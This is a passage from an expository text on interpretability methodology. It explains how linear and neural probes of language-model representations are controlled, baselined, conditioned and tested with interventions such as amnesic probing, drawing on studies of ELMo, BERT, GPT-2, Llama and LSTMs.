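The two measures disagreed most clearly on ELMo's static embeddings. A network with two hidden layers scored 93.7 percent on the real tags and 96.3 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and its static vector doesn't distinguish the two, whereas its random tag never changes. But the real tags took fewer bits to send than the random ones, at 163,000 against 267,000 with the variational code and 173,000 against 302,000 with the online code. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

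The variational code also removes unnecessary hidden units from the probe. The probe on static embeddings kept 33 and 49 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

Description length ranks ELMo's layers in the same order as accuracy does. Encoding the real tags took 85,000 bits from the first layer and 103,000 from the second. Encoding the random tags took 470,000 and 612,000, which confirms that words are harder to memorise from the second layer. So the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't mean that part of speech is easier to learn from it.

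### Objections to random labels

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the worry behind control tasks. They pointed out that every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a property *z* and a vector *h*:

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's average cost per label, in bits)

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so deliberately choosing a weak one makes the estimate worse. On this view, "the layer encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" are a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn to predict the property only if the vectors contain information about it.

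This is correct about information, but Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if no two contexts ever produce identical vectors, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Measuring information therefore can't show what BERT has contributed. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may instead make the information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Description length is one attempt to do so.

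They had more specific complaints about control tasks. Giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" has two parts of speech. The result is such an unnatural task that the best solution is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words that are new) × (share of labels that aren't the most common one)

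If 3 percent of the test words are new and the most common label covers 13 percent of cases, a lookup table with no learned weights scores 97.4 percent. Pimentel and colleagues also questioned penalising memorisation, since people learn the words of their language partly by memorising them.

A defender of control tasks can accept most of this, because the tasks are designed to reward a lookup table and so measure how well a probe can act as one. Memorising is a good way to know a word, but when the probe does it, the knowledge is in the probe's weights and not in the language model. Still, random tags are unnatural, so selectivity, the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones, is best treated as a warning about what a probe could have memorised. A linear probe's 71.2 percent on random tags doesn't show that it memorised 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real ones, because real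 tags follow patterns across words, and a probe that finds those patterns can rely less on memorising.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. They froze GPT-2 and, in place of a separate classifier, trained a prefix, a string of 200 artificial vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the right label.

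| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of these probes, but on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights it learned almost nothing, barely beating the 12.6 percent that comes from always choosing the most common tag. Resetting GPT-2's weights lowered control accuracy for all three probes, and by 67 points for the prefix, so control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe.

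Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the probe can recover a word's identity from the model. Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the ELMo reversal relies on this, so selectivity still has some use, but it is a poor way to rank very different kinds of probe. The prefix's failure on random GPT-2 isn't clear evidence in the prefix's favour either, because a prefix works through the model's own layers, and scrambling their weights disables the probe too.

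### A selective probe that reads animacy

Even a perfect control task would not rule out that a probe for grammatical role is using animacy instead. Animacy is a real property of nouns, including ones the probe has never seen, so a probe that has learned to label animate nouns as subjects doesn't need to memorise "chef" or "plumber" separately.

Suppose that half the nouns in a data set are animate, and that 87 percent of the animate nouns are subjects and 87 percent of the inanimate ones objects. The atypical nouns are the inanimate subjects and animate objects. Now imagine three layers that each hold only one kind of information about a noun. One holds the word's identity in a form that shows no resemblance between words, one holds animacy, and one holds a signal from the context that gives the true role 87 percent of the time, for typical and atypical nouns alike. For the control task,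 a coin flip gives each word a permanent role. A probe trained on each layer would have roughly these scores, in percent:

| What the layer holds | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, new words | Real task, atypical nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 87 | 100 | −13 | 50 | 0 |
| Animacy | 87 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 0 |
| Role, from context | 87 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 87 |

The control task identifies the layer that holds only word identity. It can't separate the animacy layer from the role layer, because neither animacy nor role helps a probe learn labels assigned by coin flip. Both layers have a selectivity of 37 points, the most that an accuracy of 87 percent allows when chance is 50. Only the atypical nouns separate these two layers. But those nouns can't separate the word-identity layer from the animacy layer, because a probe on either one gets every atypical noun wrong.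 A researcher therefore needs both tests to tell all three layers apart.

Measuring description length wouldn't expose the animacy probe either, because a misleading cue that is simple and usually right produces a short code. The probe's rule is about as simple as a rule can be, so its weights take very few bits to send, and it reduces the code length per label from 1 bit to about 0.56.

High selectivity supports the claim that the layer holds something which predicts the property across many words, and that the probe didn't get its score by memorising them. Barez and colleagues give a common but stronger interpretation, that high selectivity indicates a probe succeeds because the layer genuinely encodes the property. Shortly before, however, they warn that a probe may detect a feature that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. The animacy example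 shows that this warning still applies when selectivity is high.

The difference matters for research that uses selectivity as its main measure. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties through the training of two models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used selectivity to measure how well a probe could decode each property, and they describe it as isolating the part driven by the concept itself. One property was the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. If selectivity for that property rises during training, the model may be learning grammatical relations or learning which nouns are animate.

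### Controls built around a suspected cue

Researchers in 2026 were adapting control tasks to the shortcuts they expected in their own data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter appears in a word. Instead of using a control task, they tested the probes only on words that had not appeared in training. Memorised labels are useless on such a split, so accuracy on a control task would fall to chance and add no information. The probes were still more than 80 percent accurate in most layers, although the models' own answers were close to random guessing.

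A word-disjoint split rules out memorising whole words, but the animacy probe would pass it too, as the column for new words shows. Letter counting may have similar cues. Long words tend to contain more of any letter, and every word ending in "-ness" has at least two of the letter *s*. A probe could use length or a familiar ending to predict counts for new words without any count of the letters.

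Other studies shuffle the real labels, and what this control can show depends on how they are shuffled. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled them freely in a three-class task about the evidence available to a model. Across 13 models, it reports probe accuracies of 69 to 91 percent with the real labels and an average of 33.2 percent with the shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. This shows that the probes weren't separating arbitrary classes. But free shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the input, including any misleading cue, so the result would look the same if the probes trained on the real labels had relied on such a cue. The test is also easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, because a word no longer has a consistent label to memorise.

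A shuffle is more informative when it leaves the suspected cue in place. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took vectors from runs in which a model reasoned step by step, copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. They then used linear probes to predict this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position.

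Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for the probe's own capacity to learn. One follows Hewitt and Liang but gives a random label to each position instead of each word. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but randomizes which vectors are labeled successful. They scored the probes by the probability of ranking a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the real probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, the random-label control 0.615 and the shuffled control 0.552. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the corresponding figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532.

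The shuffled control is the more relevant of the two because it shows how well a probe can do using only the real relationship between position and success. Such a probe does not do very well, and the real probe beat it in all 50 combinations of task and model, though on one task the margin was only 0.042.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar design for tasks such as tracking nested brackets, where the correct label changes as the model reads. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. On the bracket task, the control probes stayed at 24 percent accuracy, the level achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 100 percent.

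When the wording contains a cue to the label, researchers can also check how well the text alone predicts that label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models attribute people's behaviour, combines shuffled labels with a classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the text, and keeps entire types of scenario out of training. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses how to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, which involves comparing two sets of items. Because the sets may differ in ways unrelated to the model's training, it requires a control with random labels and another with the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the sets.

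The same approach would work for grammatical role. A researcher could shuffle the subject and object labels among the animate nouns, and separately among the inanimate ones. In the earlier example, a probe that reads only animacy would score 87 percent on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would drop from 37 points to zero. But this works only for a cue that the researcher has thought of and can label. Selectivity is also an average over all the nouns. A probe that identified every role correctly would beat the shuffled control by only 13 points, even though it would get every atypical noun right and the animacy probe would get every one wrong.

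## Baselines that subtract what the word alone reveals

A control task changes only the labels, while a baseline keeps the real labels and gives the probe a different input, one that lacks whatever the researcher hopes to find in the layer. The researcher then credits the layer only with the difference between its score and the baseline's. The baseline may be an untrained network, a static embedding, or another model that reads the same text, and the choice can change the conclusion.

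### Untrained networks and static embeddings

An untrained network has learned nothing from text, but a probe on its vectors can still do well by recognising words, as the comparison with ELMo showed. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and attributes this to poor experimental design.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared BERT with 100 copies that had new random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not clearly beat probes on the random copies at any layer. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a layer passes this test only if at most four of the 100 copies match or beat its score. For part of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain plenty of information about part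 of speech, since the words themselves reveal much of it and random layers preserve it.

Static embeddings are usually harder to beat because they are trained on text. Besides the work on places and dates described earlier, Barenholtz reran a study that had found a "pain direction" in 25 language models, measuring how often a sentence describing pain scored higher than a matched control sentence. The rate was 91 to 100 percent for the language models, 85 to 88 percent for averaged static vectors, and 73 percent for a keyword count, where chance is 50 percent. Comparing the models only with the keyword count would have made them seem to capture much more than the words' associations.

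The same study shows how much a better baseline can shrink a model's lead. On one set of place names, a probe on Llama-2 explained 89 percent of the variance in latitude, and one on averaged word vectors explained 61 percent. Barenholtz then tried static vectors that each stood for a particular place rather than the words in its name, so towns with the same name had different vectors. A probe on these explained 79 percent, which cut Llama-2's lead from 28 points to 10. The comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because Llama-2 had to identify the place from its name.

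### Another model that reads the same text

A probe may also succeed because the text alone is enough to predict the answer. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on a different model's vectors for the same text.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave several language models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for an unkind message. Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question 42 times and answered the other 58. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe to predict which it would do from the vector at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, was 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. This could suggest that the choice between asking and answering was already determined at that point.

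Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which had not produced any of the responses. This probe scored 0.72. The small model's vectors can't reflect the large model's decision, so the probe must have relied on the prompts. The large model tended to ask for clarification when a prompt was ambiguous. The small model could account for 22 of the 37 points by which the large model's best layer beat chance.

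That leaves a gap of about 14 points. Jalal-Kamali argues that the ambiguity of the prompts doesn't fully explain it, but acknowledges that the larger model may extract more detail from the same prompt. The gap also has a margin of error of about 11 points, given 42 and 58 cases in the two groups and treating the scores as independent.

A model of similar size makes a fairer baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. They compared probes on the model's own vectors with probes on other models' vectors, scoring both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of trivia questions, the score of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe ranged from −0.010 to 0.018 across four models, so access to a model's own vectors seemed to add almost nothing.

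But the models in the main comparison both got the answer right or both got it wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer will usually predict whether Llama does too. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where the models disagreed, the model's own probe led by 0.015 to 0.034 for all four models. The average over all factual questions had hidden this small difference. On mathematics problems, the model's own probe had no consistent lead even where the models disagreed. The size of the factual lead doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, though, because on the disputed ones the other model's success is always a misleading cue.

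An even simpler baseline uses only the model's visible answer. Researchers have often claimed that a model's vectors reveal knowledge missing from its answers. In the setting usually used for such claims, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer predicted at least as well as probes on the vectors.

### Why vectors can't hold more than the sentence

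Pimentel and colleagues gave baseline comparisons a mathematical basis by treating probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the vector *h* reduces uncertainty about the label *z*, or H(z) − H(z | h). For English parts of speech, they estimated the initial uncertainty H(z) at 3.61 bits. Given a word's vector from multilingual BERT, their best probe reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits, so the vector supplied at least 3.38 bits.

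This sounds like a great deal of grammar, but the sentence itself supplies at least as much. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else, so anyone who has the sentence and a copy of BERT can produce the vectors. They can't contain any information about grammar that was missing from the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could also, in principle, list every sentence beside its vectors and use the list to look up the sentence. No information has then been lost either. Processing can't add information, so

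I(z; sentence) ≥ I(z; vectors) ≥ I(z; sentence recovered from the vectors) = I(z; sentence)

The two ends are the same quantity, so everything in between must equal it too.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of this for models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, but not for BERT. If the initial weights are random, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last token, and ordinary training doesn't change this. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no matches. In GPT-2, they recovered 100 prompts exactly from the vectors at a single layer by trying tokens at each position until the vector matched.

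For these models, then, a probe's failure at an early layer can't mean that information about the preceding words is missing, but the information may be in a form that no ordinary probe could use. After the first layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two closest vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues compared were only 0.001 apart. An exact comparison can tell two prompts apart by that difference, but a probe trained on a few thousand nouns would be unlikely to learn anything from it.

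### The gain over the word alone

To measure what context contributes, Pimentel and colleagues subtracted the information in the word from the information in the contextual embedding. They called the result the gain:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; word) = H(z | word) − H(z | h)

They estimated it in 11 languages, using static embeddings as the baseline and training 50 probes for each estimate to find the best one. For part of speech, BERT's vectors showed a gain in only five languages, always below 9 percent of the initial uncertainty. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, every language showed a gain, but the largest was 12 percent, in English.

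| English, in bits | Initial uncertainty | Left after static embedding | Left after BERT's vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4%) |
| Dependency label | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12%) |

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline. But the percentages understate BERT's contribution because they include all the uncertainty that the word alone removes. For dependency labels in English, the static embedding left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT's vector left 0.45, so BERT removed 55 percent of the uncertainty remaining after the word was known. Like average accuracy, the percentages mostly reflect easy cases, which hides a large improvement on the rest.

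The choice of baseline matters here too. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a baseline that identified each word without any prior information about which words were similar. BERT's vectors showed a gain over this baseline on part of speech in all 11 languages, from 7 percent in Urdu to 31 percent in Tamil.

Some of the estimated gains over static embeddings were negative, such as −0.13 bits for part of speech in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so contains everything the word reveals. The negative figures mean that the probes on BERT's vectors fell further short of the ideal than the probes on static embeddings did.

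A deeper problem is that, with perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to what the word alone reveals. That amount depends on the language, not on BERT, so it would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different vectors, including an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion, which is why they called for a definition of ease of extraction.

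### Information that a limited probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used a definition that Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to compute. By that measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted one, although nobody without the key can use it. Usable information limits the reader to a chosen family of probes, *V*, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then

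H_V(z | h) = the lowest average cost, in bits per label, of any probe in V that reads h

and the usable information is the reduction in that cost:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Under this definition, processing can create information. Decrypting a document makes its topic available to a simple classifier, and a layer of BERT can make grammatical role available to a linear probe. The amount of information depends on *V*, so the same layer may hold a lot of usable information for a neural network and little for a linear probe.

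Usable information doesn't by itself solve the problem of how to subtract the word. The usual method trains one probe on the layer and another on the static embedding, *e*, and subtracts:

baselined score = score(h) − score(e)

This penalises a layer for losing information about the word, even if it has gained information from the context. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the static embedding to both probes:

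conditional score = score(e and h together) − score(e)

The layer no longer needs to repeat what the word reveals, and it gets no credit for doing so. Measured in bits, the conditional score estimates

I_V(h → z | e) = H_V(z | e) − H_V(z | e, h)

### An example with 100 nouns

Suppose a test set has 90 typical nouns and 10 atypical ones, with equal numbers of subjects and objects in each group. A probe that reads only the static embedding gets the typical nouns right and the atypical ones wrong, so it scores 90 percent. Suppose also that a later layer marks the atypical nouns and encodes their correct roles, but holds no information about the roles of the others. A probe on this layer gets all 10 atypical nouns right and guesses on the other 90, getting about half of them right, so it scores about 55 percent.

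The layer holds exactly the information that the word lacks, so a probe given both gets every noun right, and the conditional score is 100 − 90 = 10 points. The baselined score is 55 − 90 = −35 points, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing to the word.

Even a linear probe can combine information from the static embedding and the layer. For example, the static embedding might contribute 1 for a subject-like word and −1 for an object-like word, while the layer contributes 2 for an atypical subject, −2 for an atypical object and 0 otherwise. "Umbrella" as a subject then gets −1 + 2 = 1, and "chef" as a subject gets 1 + 0 = 1, so the probe classifies both correctly.

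The layer's contribution looks larger in bits than the 10-point gain in accuracy might suggest, because the layer also helps with typical nouns. When it leaves a noun unmarked, the probe can assign a probability close to 1 to the role the word suggests. A probe given only the word can do no better than assign that role a probability of 0.9, which gives an average loss of 0.47 bits per noun. With both inputs, the loss falls almost to zero, so the conditional score is about 0.47 bits out of an initial 1 bit.

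### How conditioning changed the layer profiles

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear probes. These are the results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
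| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On part of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrank from 0.04 bits under ordinary probing to 0.02 bits. About half of the original lead came from the second layer losing information that the static embedding already contained.

These differences are close to noise. In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than a baselined one, because a probe can always ignore the extra input. Yet for sentiment, the first layer's conditional score was 0.17, below its baselined score of 0.18, so some estimates must be off by at least 0.01 bits.

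The results were clearer for RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers. Its baselined scores for part of speech declined in the later layers, which would normally suggest that the model was discarding grammatical information. But the conditional scores held steady much deeper into the network, so the decline came from losing information that the static embedding already contained, while the information from context remained. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels. It did not change the layer profiles for named entities or sentiment, so those profiles had not been distorted in the same way.

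### Conditioning compared with testing atypical cases

Unlike dividing a test set into typical and atypical cases, conditional probing needs no threshold and avoids the selection effect of sorting nouns by a static probe's errors. It also works as well with 17 labels as with two.

But the result is still an average over the whole test set. As with the shuffled control for animacy, a layer can add at most 13 points when the baseline is already at 87 percent, so a small conditional score may reflect how little room there was to improve. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes reporting a ceiling alongside the baseline, which is how well anyone could predict the property from the full input. In the example with 100 nouns, the layer added 10 of a possible 10 points.

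The average also can't show which cases improved. Suppose another test set has 80 typical nouns and 20 from reversible sentences, where the word favours neither role. The word alone again scores 90 percent, since guessing gets half of the 20 right. A layer that identifies the role of all 20 adds 10 points, the same as the layer that corrected 10 atypical nouns. Yet its evidence may be enough only when the word favours neither role, and too weak to override a misleading word. Scoring the atypical nouns separately would distinguish the two layers. Researchers could do this with the conditional probes, as long as they chose the atypical nouns independently of those probes.

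Conditioning on a noun's static embedding also removes only that noun's own lexical cue. In the earlier example, "baffled" and "map" reveal the role of "traveler". If a later layer's vector for "traveler" reflects the presence of those two words, a probe could use them to get the role right. The conditional score would count this as information from context, even though the layer might encode nothing about the sentence's structure. A stricter baseline would also give both probes the static embeddings of the verb and the other noun. Any gain from the layer could then no longer come just from knowing which three words were involved.

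## Interventions that test whether a model uses the information

Even the strictest baseline shows only that a layer makes information available, not that the model uses it. Suppose the second entry of a vector is 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. A probe can read a word's grammatical role perfectly from that entry. But if the model's next step multiplies the entry by zero, changing it won't affect the output.

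### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a particular property couldn't help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense didn't vary and couldn't help predict the answer. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the same size from the full set.

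The probes did about equally well in both conditions. These are the accuracies for one of the networks, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, where chance is 50 percent:

| Property probed | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the static word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers trained on the full set starting from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. The constant sets also weren't perfectly uniform, because the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 percent of the time.

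A synthetic task avoided both problems. The networks read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to classify whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, regardless of the correct answer. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a probe detected whether the useless *c* was present with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50.2 percent for always giving the more common answer. An LSTM processes every letter in a string, so a trace of the *c* may have stayed in its vector. Smaller networks kept less information about the *c*.

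The researchers also tried to make the network discard the *c* by training the network to defeat a second classifier trained to detect it. In one run, that classifier's accuracy ended at 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected the *c* 94.5 percent of the time.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. A linear probe identifies a direction *w*, of length 1, along which the vectors for different labels differ. Projection then deletes the part of each vector that lies along it:

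h′ = h − (h · w) w

If *h* is (2, 3) and the probe's direction *w* is (1, 0), deleting that direction from *h* leaves (0, 3). A new probe can often find the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the training and deletion until a linear probe could barely beat always choosing the most common label. With many labels, each round deletes one direction per label.

Deleting directions can harm a model regardless of what those directions encode. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its last step, to test whether the loss of that property could explain the damage.

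BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its word-prediction accuracy before any removal was 94 percent. It could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
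| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues removed information about six linguistic properties from a model's representations and found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on word prediction (p = 0.87). Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing that information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them caused the largest drop in word prediction accuracy.

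But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the number of deleted directions ranged from 22 to 738. The experiment is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't guarantee use, but weak evidence that probe scores and use are unrelated. The phrase result also depended on the set-up. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

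Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than deleting the targeted ones. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. For dependency labels, this meant deleting 41 directions. A probe's accuracy fell to 14.3 percent, close to the 11.4 percent from always choosing the most common label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent after deleting 41 random directions. BERT therefore seems to use information about dependency labels, but removing it lowered word prediction accuracy by about 15 points, and most of the original 87-point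 drop probably came from removing other information.

### Why one direction isn't enough

A common shortcut is to delete only the direction that the probe found. Researchers then judge whether the model needed the property by whether its performance drops. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, calls this kind of deletion a test of "Necessity".

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows unless the deletion has removed the property, which researchers can check by training a new probe on the altered vectors. Suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, so that its vector is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting that entry gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry. Performance drops if the model's next step reads the first entry and stays the same if it reads the second,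 even though the vector still contains *y* in both cases.

Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of several designs. The three tasks were to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even, to combine a series of reorderings of three objects, and to track how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs. The deletion reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task. On the other two tasks it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, which would normally suggest that the models didn't need the information.

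Repeated projection reversed that conclusion. Jiang measured the loss as a share of the model's lead over chance:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, the average drop was between 78 and 98 percent for nine of the ten combinations of task and network design. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 3.9 percent. In one run of the tenth combination, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4 percent after the deletion, essentially chance, but the model still solved the task.

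The method was less conclusive for larger models and on the bracket task. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 removals brought the probe down to chance before reaching Jiang's limit of 256 directions. On the bracket task, removals in the small networks reached the limit of 100 out of 128 directions, and deleting 100 random directions also did serious damage.

Jiang also found that in the 160-million-parameter model, the bracket probe was most accurate at the final layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. The layer where a probe is most accurate therefore needn't be the one where the model is most sensitive to a change.

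### How averaging can hide the effect of an intervention

An average can hide the effect of an intervention, just as it can hide a probe's errors on atypical cases. This is an inference from the mixture of cases, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model predicts 10,000 words, and 1,000 of the predictions depend on who did what to whom. In 870 of these, the words alone suggest the correct roles. In the other 130, they suggest the wrong roles, so the model needs word order to identify the right ones.

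A researcher now removes the information about word order. The model falls back on the words, so nothing changes for the 870, but accuracy on the 130 drops from 90 to 10 percent. The drop in average accuracy over all 10,000 words is

0.10 × 0.13 × 80 points ≈ 1 point

In the amnesic probing experiments, deleting 133 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.4 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence a model uses a property when deleting random directions does as much harm as deleting the ones that encode the property. By that rule, if a random control caused a similar drop here, the researcher would find no evidence that the model uses word order, even though the model now fails on nearly every case that requires word order.

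In their results, removing part-of-speech information (the 12-tag version) with the predicted words hidden lowered accuracy by about 24 points on average. The drop was 9 points for nouns and 78 for particles, a group of small words that includes "to".

### Interventions scored on misleading sentences

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, measured this kind of difference directly. They took an LSTM with 1,300 internal units, fixed each unit's value at zero in turn, and tested whether the network still preferred the right verb form. Silencing one unit, number 988, mainly affected singular subjects far from their verbs:

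| Test sentences | Intact network | Unit 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | Less than 10% lower |
| "The boy openly and deliberately greets" | 98.7 | 82 |
| "The boy near the car greets" | 99.2 | Less than 10% lower |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | Less than 10% lower |

Silencing unit 988 reduced the network almost to guessing when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb, but someone who looked only at the natural sentences would have had little reason to notice the unit. Lakretz and colleagues likewise concluded that carefully built test sentences are needed. An average doesn't always hide such effects, though, since silencing the corresponding unit for plural subjects lowered accuracy on the natural sentences to 75.3 percent.

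The network still handled the easy sentences correctly because other units also carried number information. A classifier trained on those units as the network read the subject stayed accurate for the next few words, but its predictions reversed once a noun of the opposite number appeared. These units tracked the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for most sentences.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast in BERT. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", so BERT must work out that "the officers love" is a separate clause. The researchers hid the verb and used repeated projection to find eight directions that encode whether a word is inside such a clause. They then set the signs of the vector's components along these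 directions so that it wrongly placed the verb inside the clause, and made the components four times larger instead of deleting them.

In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, this raised BERT's probability of error by up to 14 points. It made no significant difference when the nouns matched or when there was no such clause. Probes could detect the clause information at every layer, but changing it had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

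The reverse intervention, which strengthened the correct information, lowered the error by at most 2 points, because BERT was already right on most of these sentences. On the sentences it had originally got wrong, the error fell by up to 16 points.

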